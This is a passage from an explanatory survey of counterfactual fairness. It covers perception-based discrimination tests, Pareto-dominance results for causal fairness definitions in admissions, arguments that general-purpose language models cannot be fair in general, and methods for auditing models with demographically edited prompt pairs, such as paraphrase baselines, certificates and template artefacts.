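Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that it is unclear which alternative world we should imagine. To assess the claim that Nora would have been admitted if she were not Latina, we could imagine that her grandparents came from another country, or that she has the same family in a society that classifies it differently. The claim could be true in one of these worlds and false in the other. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works, and so agree on which worlds are similar. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and form different models of it. They ask designers who use counterfactuals to write down what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which features they hold fixed and why.

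In the hiring example, the software gives Nadia 74 instead of 70 when someone changes the entry for sex, and this is true whatever sex is. The objection is to calling those four points the effect of sex on its own. The full fourteen points are more vulnerable because they depend on there being a male Nadia with a particular career. A constructivist could accept the equation for experience as a summary of how differently society treats men and women. But to calculate Nadia's score as a man, we must also assume that this equation would stay the same after the change, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption.

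One proposal is to replace causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a category, which people could use to debate when it is wrong to act on that category. The proposal is still a sketch, so an auditor who wanted a number would have to use one of the causal methods or compare groups.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The main reply is to change what the decision-maker believes about a person instead of changing the person. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes this approach and illustrates it with studies of race in death penalty decisions. The subject of the experiment is now the prosecutor or employer, and the treatment is the race they perceive, which a researcher can vary.

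Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* explains that we can treat the decision-maker's first perception of the trait as the start of the treatment, which also solves the problem of timing. Whatever was settled before then, such as an applicant's qualifications, can be held fixed, but anything recorded later is suspect. For example, a police officer might describe a driver's movements as furtive because of the driver's race, so comparing only drivers with the same description could hide discrimination.

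Audit studies follow this logic by presenting employers with matched applicants or résumés that signal different races. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people consider these studies the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perception when they defend treating race as a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this defence because people disagree about what they perceive as race, just as they disagree about what race is.

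Kohler-Hausmann lists the method's assumptions. The signal must give every decision-maker the same definite idea of a racial category, and it must not matter how they came to perceive it. One decision-maker's answer also must not depend on which applicants the others saw. The last condition is easy to meet with a language model, because separate runs don't affect each other. The others are harder to meet, because a name, a stated race and a dialect could change a model's answer by different amounts, and a name can also suggest a person's age or class.

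Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offer a related solution, which treats race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. Researchers choose one element that they can change and that matters to their question, which makes clear what an experiment varies. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this approach assumes each element would have the same effects outside the bundle, when its meaning comes from the other elements.

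The perception method is seriously limited because it ignores everything that happened before the decision. Kohler-Hausmann quotes Greiner and Rubin as saying that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". In Nadia's case, the method can detect the four points that come directly from sex, but not the ten that come from a longer career. A court that wants to know whether this employer treated her differently may need only the four. But counterfactual fairness covers all fourteen, so the reply works for the direct effect but not for the original definition.

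Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether the method can isolate even the direct effect, because a prosecutor may read the same facts differently depending on a person's race. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black man and a white man, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black men face a higher risk of arrest, only the Black man's clean record will be surprising. If police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may see the white man as out of place.

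Some psychological research supports this. In one experiment that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothing as white. So an experimenter who changes only the name on a file may also change how readers interpret the rest of it.

This matters most when a study finds no difference. Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their alleged offences and arrest records were similar. They concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging, but noted that their study did not measure discrimination at earlier stages such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this interpretation assumes people with equal records should receive equal treatment. Someone who thinks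 prosecutors should account for heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could see the same rates as unfair.

They say explicitly that discrimination can be tested. They want researchers to state what they think people perceive when perceiving race, and which similarities should entitle people to equal treatment. Path-specific fairness already requires something similar, since someone must decide which causal paths to permit. If a prosecutor decides differently on two versions of a file, that difference is a fact about the prosecutor, but calling it discrimination also requires a view about what the prosecutor should have done.

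### Policies that every party would reject

A definition can be clear and still have bad consequences. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants more students from an under-represented group. They measure the value of admitting an applicant with record x as

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if from the under-represented group, otherwise 0)

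The number λ measures how much someone values diversity, and it can be zero or any positive number. It may differ from person to person. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if everyone, whatever their λ, would prefer another policy that keeps to the same limit on places.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants. In their model, race affects educational opportunities, which in turn affect academic preparation and test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. The researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness, with λ = 1/4. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

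The lottery follows from a short argument:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission under some policy. Suppose it is 60%.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires that their average chance would also be 60% if they belonged to the other group.
3. If they might have had any test score in that group, 60% is an average over all its scores. No score can have a chance above 60%, so every score in that group must have a chance of exactly 60%.
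4. Anyone in the first group would therefore have a 60% chance in the second, so their actual chance must be 60% too.

An invented example illustrates the harm. A college has 100 places and 400 applicants. Group 0 has 100 strong applicants and 100 weaker ones, while group 1, which is under-represented, has 50 strong applicants and 150 weaker ones. If admitted, 90% of the strong applicants and 50% of the weaker ones would graduate. The committee can tell who is strong, but any applicant might have been strong or weak had they belonged to the other group.

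| Policy | Students from group 1 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 50 | 65 |
| Lottery among strong applicants | 33 | 90 |
| 50 strong and 10 weaker from group 1, 40 strong from group 0 | 60 | 86 |

Only the first policy is counterfactually fair, and the third is better for everyone with λ of zero or more. Group 1 would have 50 graduates under the third policy, compared with 30 under the general lottery.

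Permitting some causal paths does not always prevent the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues also considered a rule that lets race affect admission through academic preparation, but not through advantages in taking the test, such as access to coaching. This rule led to the same lottery because the committee saw only a score that mixed preparation with those advantages. If the committee had had a separate record of preparation, it could have used that record to admit students without breaking the rule.

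The main theorem is more general. For most of these definitions and almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy the definition are strongly Pareto dominated. As in the argument for faithfulness, "almost every" means that exceptions exist but require an exact coincidence. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires the college to admit equal shares of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. An efficient policy has one cut-off for each group. The number of places and the requirement for applicants who would graduate together determine both cut-offs, so the requirement for those who would not can hold only by chance. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions.

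The lottery argument fails if race changes every applicant's score by the same amount. If everyone in group 0 would score exactly 50 points lower as a member of group 1, a cut-off 50 points lower for group 1 is counterfactually fair. Similarly, in the hiring model, being a man adds exactly two years to everyone's experience, so a fair score can still distinguish between applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. The committee could also avoid a lottery by using information that race does not influence. If it knew applicants' ages, it could admit people by age and ignore their test scores, which would be fair under the definition but would make little sense as an admissions policy.

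A weaker definition, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Some efficient policies satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient policy does in a common situation where the under-represented group has a lower average chance of graduating, given certain assumptions about how those chances are distributed.

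The best reply to this argument is that the model leaves out people whom counterfactual fairness is meant to protect. Everyone in the model judges a policy only by who gets in and who graduates. An applicant who thinks her race should make no difference to her own chances might accept fewer graduates in exchange for that protection. This reply is less convincing if the definition is meant to help a disadvantaged group, since in the example that group loses both places and degrees.

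The available alternatives also matter. The third policy in the table sets a lower standard for group 1, which would be hard for an American college to defend after the Supreme Court case against Harvard that ended affirmative action. Without that policy, the choice is between the two lotteries, and the parties no longer agree. The lottery among strong applicants produces 25 more graduates but admits 17 fewer people from group 1, so someone who valued diversity enough would prefer the general lottery.

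This result is compatible with Anthis and Veitch's proof that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one in an unbiased population, because the two results apply to disparities that arose in different ways. Anthis and Veitch assume that the association between the attribute and the outcome is purely spurious, so a fair predictor loses no useful information. In the admissions example, race affects preparation and preparation affects graduation, so a policy that ignores everything race influences must ignore much of what predicts success.

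Nilforoshan and colleagues would choose policies by their expected consequences and include the value of diversity in the goal. This still requires causal reasoning, because a college must estimate how admission would affect each applicant. It must also choose λ, the weight given to diversity, and people disagree about what that weight should be.

### One model for many uses

Unlike a college choosing among applicants, the developer of a language model often can't say who will be affected or what is being decided, because people use the same model to write emails, assess résumés and answer medical questions. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose model can be fair across all these uses, even by a single demanding standard.

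Anthis and colleagues begin with fairness through unawareness. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but sensitive attributes are harder to remove from text. Their example is a sentence about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" would also remove the clue that she probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Text can also reveal attributes that it doesn't state, and they cite research in which language models guessed the age, location and gender of Reddit users from what they had written. Attributes like these pervade the training data as well as the prompts, and developers publish too little about that data for outsiders to check whether the attributes have been removed.

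Unawareness is not necessary for counterfactual fairness, so its failure doesn't show that counterfactual fairness is out of reach. But the spread of attributes through text is a more direct problem. If an applicant's background has shaped every part of her cover letter, Fawkes and Evans's result on constant predictors implies that a strictly fair score would almost always have to ignore the letter. An employer who wants the score to reflect the letter needs a definition that allows her background some influence on the score.

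Anthis and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model has no clear target population. A model that shortlists everyone with a degree satisfies demographic parity in a city where half of each group has a degree, but violates it in a city where the shares are 60% and 40%. A tool for predicting reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, where officials can check the rates. A language model has users in many places, and its training text is not a sample of people with recorded characteristics. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every data distribution.

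The causal structure also differs between uses. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Someone asking for help with an email about a conflict at work may want the reply to take gender into account. Even when two users agree that sex should make no difference, they need different counterfactuals, because changing a person's sex would alter a medical history and a résumé in different ways. Removing information about gender from the model would help the lender but make the model less useful to the doctor and the email writer. To avoid this, developers would have to change how the model handles gender for only one task, which Anthis and colleagues considered infeasible with the methods available at the time.

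Finally, a system built from fair parts may be unfair. Suppose a firm uses one model to screen résumés and another to screen cover letters, and interviews people who pass both. Each model satisfies demographic parity because it passes half of the men and half of the women. But if the same men pass both screens, and every woman who passes one fails the other, the firm interviews half of the men and none of the women, so the system as a whole violates demographic parity.

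This argument is weaker against a strict individual definition. If neither model's decision about anyone would change with that person's sex, the combined decision wouldn't change either. But a developer would have to show this for the inputs each model receives in the combined system. These inputs may include text from another model that the developer never tested.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They also leave open how far a model could partly satisfy a fairness metric, and whether someone might devise a better framework for general-purpose systems. Their title therefore uses "impossibility" in a different sense from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which proves that specific conditions conflict. Their argument is still strong against a developer who claims that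 a model is fair in general, because the developer could not say for which people, decisions or causal graph the claim holds.

This argument is much weaker against a claim about one defined use. A firm that scores applications for a single job can identify its applicants, the protected attribute and the outcome it cares about, then draw a causal graph that others can criticise. The graph may be wrong and the data may not identify the effect, but a firm with table-based software has those problems too. The firm would also have to test the whole system, including its own instructions to the model, and test again if the model or the applicants changed.

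Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations of this kind, tied to a particular context and its possible harms. They cite Anthis and Veitch's work as an example of adapting a technical framework to a context. They expect little from "trick tests", such as checking whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession. They ask developers to publish information about how people use their models and to involve those people in designing evaluations.

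Because evaluating every use carefully would take too much work, they suggest that AI systems could help generate and run the tests. A model might also learn to follow a general instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness suits the context. This would answer part of their argument, since the same model could ignore gender for the lender and consider it for the doctor. But they warn that a model used to enforce fairness could reinforce its own blind spots, especially those its developers don't know about.

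### Rewriting a text and changing its author

Even when a language model has only one use, the usual way of testing it may not match the definition of counterfactual fairness. Anthis and colleagues criticise a review of fairness research that covers counterfactual fairness only through two papers that alter a model's input, one of them by converting Standard American English into African American English. They object that a realistic counterfactual would differ in more than writing style or any other feature visible in the text.

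A researcher can take a cover letter by an applicant who grew up speaking Standard American English and rewrite it in African American English without changing any facts about her career. But if she had grown up in a different community, she might have gone to another school, had different referees or applied for a different job. She might also have written the letter in Standard American English anyway, because many people change how they write for an employer. The rewritten letter may therefore not match any letter she would have sent if she had grown up elsewhere.

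The test is still useful because it shows how the model responds to a dialect when the facts are the same. It is an audit study with the model as the decision-maker, and it has the same limits as other audit studies. To estimate the effects of having lived a different life, a researcher needs evidence about how people's lives and writing differ between groups. Plečko's method takes this evidence from data on a real population, but it estimates effects for groups and can't recover the letter this applicant would have written.

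## Experiments that change a demographic detail in a prompt

A firm that scores applicants with a language model can send it Nadia's résumé twice, once under her own name and once under the name Daniel. Researchers widely use such prompt pairs, which differ only in a stated or implied attribute of a person. Finding a difference between the model's two answers is easy, but identifying its cause is harder.

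### From a prompt pair to an estimate

The experiment has four steps:

1. **Write the pair.** Take a realistic prompt and change the attribute, along with any pronouns or titles that must agree with it. Leave every other word alone.
2. **Sample answers.** Send each prompt in a separate conversation with the same settings. Repeat this many times, or read the probabilities of the possible answers if the developer provides them.
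3. **Measure the difference.** For a yes-or-no question, this could be the change in the probability of a yes, or the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the model's categorical answer changes. For longer answers, it could be a difference in content or tone.
4. **Test it.** Compare the two answers within each pair before averaging over pairs, because applicants differ from one another far more than the two versions of one résumé do. Then allow for the number of comparisons.

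Repeated runs matter because a model's answers are partly random. If a model outputs "yes" for a résumé 90% of the time, two runs on the same unedited résumé will give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if each version is run only once, 18% of the answers could flip even if the edit has no effect. Some researchers remove this noise by using the same random draws for both runs.

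The causal quantity follows from the equation for the score, S = h(T, U₄), where T is the text and U₄ is the random draws. With t for the original prompt and t′ for the edited one, the experiment estimates

effect of the edit = E[h(t′, U₄)] − E[h(t, U₄)]

where E is the average over the random draws. This is the effect on one model, at one setting, of replacing one text with another. A person can't live two lives, but a model can process both texts, so the effect can be estimated separately for every pair. Researchers should still report more than the average effect, because gains and losses can cancel.

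Counterfactual fairness concerns the résumé a woman would have written if she had been a man, which might differ in more than the words edited in the prompt. A model could therefore give the same score to both prompts in every pair and still fail the definition.

### From toxicity filters to career advice

Garg and colleagues applied this design to text classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). Filters for abusive comments had rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Garg and colleagues swapped the identity terms in a sentence and measured how much the score changed. They required the score to stay the same and called this counterfactual token fairness, an accurate name because the test changes tokens rather than people. They also noted that some swaps should change the score, because an insult aimed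 at one group may be harmless when it names another.

DiscrimEval, which a team at Anthropic released in 2023, extended the design to decisions by language models. In each scenario, the model gives a yes-or-no recommendation about a person whose age, race and gender the tester fills in. In some scenarios, Claude 2.0 favoured or disfavoured people because of these details. Wording the instructions carefully greatly reduced both effects.

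Open-ended answers need a different measure, because two good answers rarely match word for word. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts the format of a software test. Its framework, CAFFE, records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two answers must be to pass. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes, each stored as a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. A language model turns each entry into pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is the same question about straight men.

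The results depend heavily on how similarity is measured. Parziale and colleagues ran 10,858 pairs of prompts and counted a pair as a failure if the similarity between a model's two answers was below 0.9. With latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed on 75% of the pairs, Mistral 7B on 89% and Llama 2 7B on 93%. With a measure based on the language model BERT, every model failed on fewer than 10%.

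Parziale and colleagues adopted latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. But nobody had established which pairs were really unfair, so a higher count could mean more false alarms. The same doubt applies to their comparison with METAL, an earlier framework. On one type of prompt, Llama 2's reported failure rate was about 32% with METAL and 94% with CAFFE. Parziale and colleagues also don't describe testing how often two wordings of the same question about the same group would fail. They acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester. That judgement is essential for pairs like the one about gay and straight men, because a good answer about gay men's lives should differ from one about straight men's.

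*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) examined the tone of models' replies. The researchers wrote 30 requests for career advice and put one of eight self-descriptions before each, such as a younger male immigrant or an older woman born in the United States. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 70B refused any request. But GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (0.73 versus 0.40 per 100 words, p = 0.012). Llama's replies were less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (0.55 versus 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.047).

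This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Eight descriptions can be paired in 28 ways, which gives 224 comparisons across four measures and two models. If the descriptions made no difference, about 11 of these would still have a p-value below 0.05. Correcting for just the 28 comparisons on one measure would require a p-value below 0.0018, and the smallest that Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report is 0.012. They also collected only one reply per prompt, and the gap in hedging is at most about half a word in a 150-word reply. They describe their results as exploratory and in need of replication.

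### Certifying a rate of biased answers

A result on a fixed list of prompts does not show how often a model would fail on new ones. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore propose a certificate, which is a range for the true rate of unbiased answers, with a stated level of confidence. The procedure is:

1. Define a probability distribution over sets of prompts, where the prompts in a set differ only in the demographic group they mention.
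2. Draw sets from it independently and collect the model's answer to every prompt.
3. Run a bias detector, a program that labels each set of answers as biased or unbiased.
4. Calculate a confidence interval from the number of unbiased sets. Chaudhary and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which relies on exact probabilities for counts.

Suppose the firm draws 50 pairs of résumés and the detector finds no bias in any of them. If the true rate of biased pairs were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

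(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Fifty clean pairs are therefore compatible with bias in about one pair in seventeen. A single biased pair among the 50 would raise the bound to 9.1%. To bring it below 1%, the firm would need 299 clean pairs. Chaudhary and colleagues use two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider, so for 50 clean samples their interval for the unbiased share is 93% to 100%.

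In the experiments, each certificate covered one set of prompts with a random prefix. Some prefixes were meaningless strings of tokens, and others were variations on texts that people had written to get around a model's safety training. Without a prefix, Mistral 7B gave unbiased answers to all 250 pairs of prompts about gender and occupations. With prefixes that mixed several of those texts, the certificates bounded its rate of unbiased answers between 22% and 42% on average. GPT-4's rate was 99.8% without a prefix, and its average bounds with the mixed prefixes were 80% and 96%.

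A certificate covers only the distribution that its author defined. The firm's 50 pairs support a claim about other pairs drawn in the same way, but not about applicants for a different job or the next version of the model. The calculation also assumes independent draws, so 50 slight variations on one résumé would not count as 50 samples. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining distributions of prompts, including conversations with several turns, and drawing independent samples from them.

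A certificate describes a model's average behavior over the distribution of prompts it covers. A model that gives biased answers 1% of the time could give all of them to applicants from one small profession. An attacker who searches for bad prompts could also elicit biased answers much more often than random sampling would.

The detector's errors also affect the certificate. For the prompts about occupations, the detector's labels matched human judgments in 76% of cases. If a detector caught only half of the biased pairs, an upper bound of 5.8% on flagged pairs would mean an upper bound of 11.6% on biased pairs. More samples would narrow the interval without correcting this error. Because a refusal counts as unbiased, a model that refused every request could receive a certificate with a very low upper bound on bias.

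### Separating the attribute from its wording

A model might change its answer after a demographic edit because of the attribute, or because any edit can change its answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex was relevant. When they swapped the gendered words in each question, such as "he" and "male", a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

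Changing an attribute in a prompt requires changing words, so the edit is a compound treatment, one that bundles the attribute with its wording. A researcher could signal that a patient is a woman with a first name, with pronouns or with the word "female", and each could affect the answer differently. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if all these versions have the same effect, an assumption statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. It resembles Kohler-Hausmann's condition for audit studies, that it must not matter how a decision-maker came to perceive someone's race. The effect of one specific edit is still well defined, but we can't automatically attribute it to gender.

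Yang and colleagues therefore add a baseline edit, a change of wording that keeps the meaning, and compare

change under the attribute edit − change under the baseline edit

An attribute edit and the paraphrase it is compared with should be about the same size. On a question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless. For each attribute edit, Yang and colleagues had another language model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. As a simpler baseline, they added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt.

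The effect of the gender swap on the exam questions remained in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, where the flip rate was 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases (p = 0.038). Both rates were about half those of the smaller model. A study without the paraphrase baseline would have reported an effect of 7.4% instead of the difference of 1.4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also revisited published results. MedPerturb is a dataset of 100 patient descriptions, and its creators had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. For each description, the model answers whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic and needs resources such as laboratory tests. Yang and colleagues tried four edits on two Llama models:

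- swapping the patient's gender
- removing all signs of gender
- adding uncertain phrases such as "I think"
- adding colourful language such as exclamations

With five measures of change, there were 120 tests. After correction for multiple comparisons, only five showed a larger effect than the paraphrase did. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, not for either gender edit.

Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, and this comparison alone would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than the random variation between runs. Only two of those 14 changes also exceeded the paraphrase baseline, although the two comparisons used different statistics.

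To check whether the test found so few effects because it was too strict, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male. After a gender swap, the smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answers. The method can therefore detect a large effect, but this check does not show how well it detects the small effects that matter in a fairness audit.

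The baseline is harder to interpret in their replication of Q-Pain, a study of whether models would give pain medication to patients of different races and genders. With GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. In four of those five, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This shows that GPT-2's answers depend on wording in general, but race may also have had an effect, because an answer can depend on both.

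### Changes that do not flip the answer

The flip rate measures only how often changing the demographic detail changes the model's most probable answer. If the probability of a yes falls from 95% to 85%, yes is still the most probable answer, so the flip rate doesn't change. But if the firm samples the model's answers according to their probabilities, the applicant's chance of rejection triples, from 5% to 15%.

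More sensitive measures use the probabilities themselves. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the answer distributions P and Q before and after an edit, with M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], summed over the possible answers k. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It can rank two changes in the opposite order from the flip rate:

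| Probability of yes before | After | Answer flips? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 51% | 49% | Yes | 0.0003 |

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities reliably detected moderate effects, but the flip rate usually did not. The problem is worst when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. The smaller Llama model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources such as tests, so an edit could shift its probabilities considerably without changing an answer.

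Neither kind of measure shows which group an edit favours. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's occupation. They then swapped the gender in each biography, coding d as +1 for a change to female and −1 for a change to male, and estimated β in

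change in log-odds of "professor" = β × d + error

For the larger model, β was about −0.5, so changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. The effect was far too consistent to be chance. Yet gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because the model usually put nearly all the probability on one occupation. When the log-odds are 15, losing half a unit makes no visible difference to the probability. If a biography gave "professor" a probability of 50%, the same change would lower it to 38%. An auditor who tests only clear cases could miss a bias that affects borderline applicants.

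These measures need the probabilities of the possible answers, which developers of closed models often withhold. An auditor can estimate them by running each prompt many times, but this costs more. The measures also don't suit open-ended answers, which have no short list of options. Some researchers instead compare the scores a reward model gives such answers.

### What a null result leaves open

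Yang and colleagues also applied their baseline to DiscrimEval. They used 70 scenarios and compared a white man aged 60 with 14 other profiles that differed in gender, race or age. In Llama 3.1 70B, making the man Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, and making him 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. A rise of 1.00 would turn a 50% chance of a yes into 73%. But in both Llama models they tested, none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size.

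This does not refute the original finding, which concerned Claude 2.0. It also doesn't establish that the Llama models are fair, because the tests measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two edits change the scores of four résumés as follows:

| | Résumé 1 | Résumé 2 | Résumé 3 | Résumé 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
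| Change to female | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Paraphrase | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The gender edit and the paraphrase each move every score by five points, so a test that compares only the size of the changes finds no difference between them. But the gender edit always puts women five points lower, while the paraphrase doesn't consistently favour men or women. The regression on the biographies would detect this pattern. Yang and colleagues did not use it for DiscrimEval because each profile there is a separate category compared with one reference person, which suits a signed regression less well. A directional test on the same scenarios might still find discrimination.

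Small samples are another reason for caution, because a test with only 70 scenarios or 100 patients can miss a modest effect, especially after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly. In a medical description, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" could reasonably affect a diagnosis. The baseline would then be too high, making a real effect of gender harder to detect. Yang and colleagues say that a null result does not necessarily mean there is no effect.

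Counterfactual invariance requires the prediction to stay the same when the patient's gender changes, so a model does not satisfy it merely because gender swaps change its answers no more often than paraphrases do. The smaller DeepSeek model changed its answer on about 137 of the 919 questions when the gender was swapped. Rewording a question is about as likely to change the diagnosis, which shows that the model has a more general problem. Knowing this helps a developer choose a remedy, because training the model to ignore gender might leave it just as sensitive to wording.

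A null result applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, for example, differences by race and gender appeared once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. People in real chats rarely list demographic facts about themselves, so an audit whose prompts state the attribute outright may not reflect how a model treats them.

### Distortions from templates

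Many audits fill a fixed sentence with the names of different groups. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that when tested with such templates, models classified text about white people as negative unusually often. This surprising pattern was consistent across many models, several sets of templates and different classification methods.

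*The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the experiments in detail. In one set, the researchers trained models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They inserted the names of six racial groups into templates such as one praising a "splendid show" of a group's heritage. For each group, they counted how often a model labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and compared this with the average for all groups. For most models, the rate for white people was significantly above the average. Some models also had higher rates for African Americans and Asians, but by a smaller margin.

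The researchers suspect that the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a trait only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers have often specified that a president or chief executive is Black or female, but seldom that one is white or male. "White president" is therefore a more unusual phrase than "Black president" in the text that models learn from. A template that swaps the two words changes how unusual the sentence is as well as the person's race.

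This remains a hypothesis. The models might instead have learned that writers who mention "white heritage" are often discussing racial conflict. The negative label would then reflect how people use the phrase rather than how rare it is. Under either explanation, the template results would not show that a model is biased against white applicants.

A paraphrase of the same length would not correct this distortion, because it might not contain an equally unusual phrase. Adding a version that mentions no race would help show whether the word "white" causes the effect. But readers may assume a person is white when no race is mentioned, so that version is not neutral either. An auditor could also signal race through names or other details and check whether the results agree. If the results differ, the auditor should report the effect of each signal separately instead of a single effect of race.

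### When the answers should differ

Flip rates and similarity thresholds count every changed answer as a fault, which makes sense only if the attribute should not affect the answer. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, where a good answer may depend on who is asking. Yang and colleagues removed the medical questions in which sex was relevant, and say their method measures how sensitive a model is, not whether the sensitivity is appropriate.

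Excluding these questions leaves part of fairness untested. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair model must sometimes treat groups differently. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that tells both they have the same obligations is wrong. They call the ability to make such distinctions difference awareness. Their benchmark contains about 16,000 questions and separates matters of fact, like the draft, from matters of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. This separation is useful because the law can settle the question about the draft, while people may reasonably disagree about the insult.

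Wang and her colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make difference awareness worse. This is a predictable risk of training a model to give everyone the same answer. Suppose an audit contains 100 prompt pairs whose answers should match and 100 whose answers should differ:

| | Flips when answers should match | Flips when answers should differ | Overall flip rate |
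|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores sex | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Model that is always right | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

An auditor who looked only for a low flip rate would choose the model that is wrong on half of the pairs. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately avoids this, but someone must first sort the pairs, which takes the same kind of judgement as deciding which causal paths to permit.

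Even when an answer should change, it can change by too much. Suppose the odds of a disease are twice as high for women as for men with the same symptoms. If a model gives a man a 20% chance of having the disease, changing the patient to a woman should raise the figure to 33%. An increase to 60% would exaggerate a real difference, while no change would miss it. A prompt pair shows how much the model's estimate changed, but the correct figure must come from data on patients.

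## Interventions on a model's random sampling and internal states

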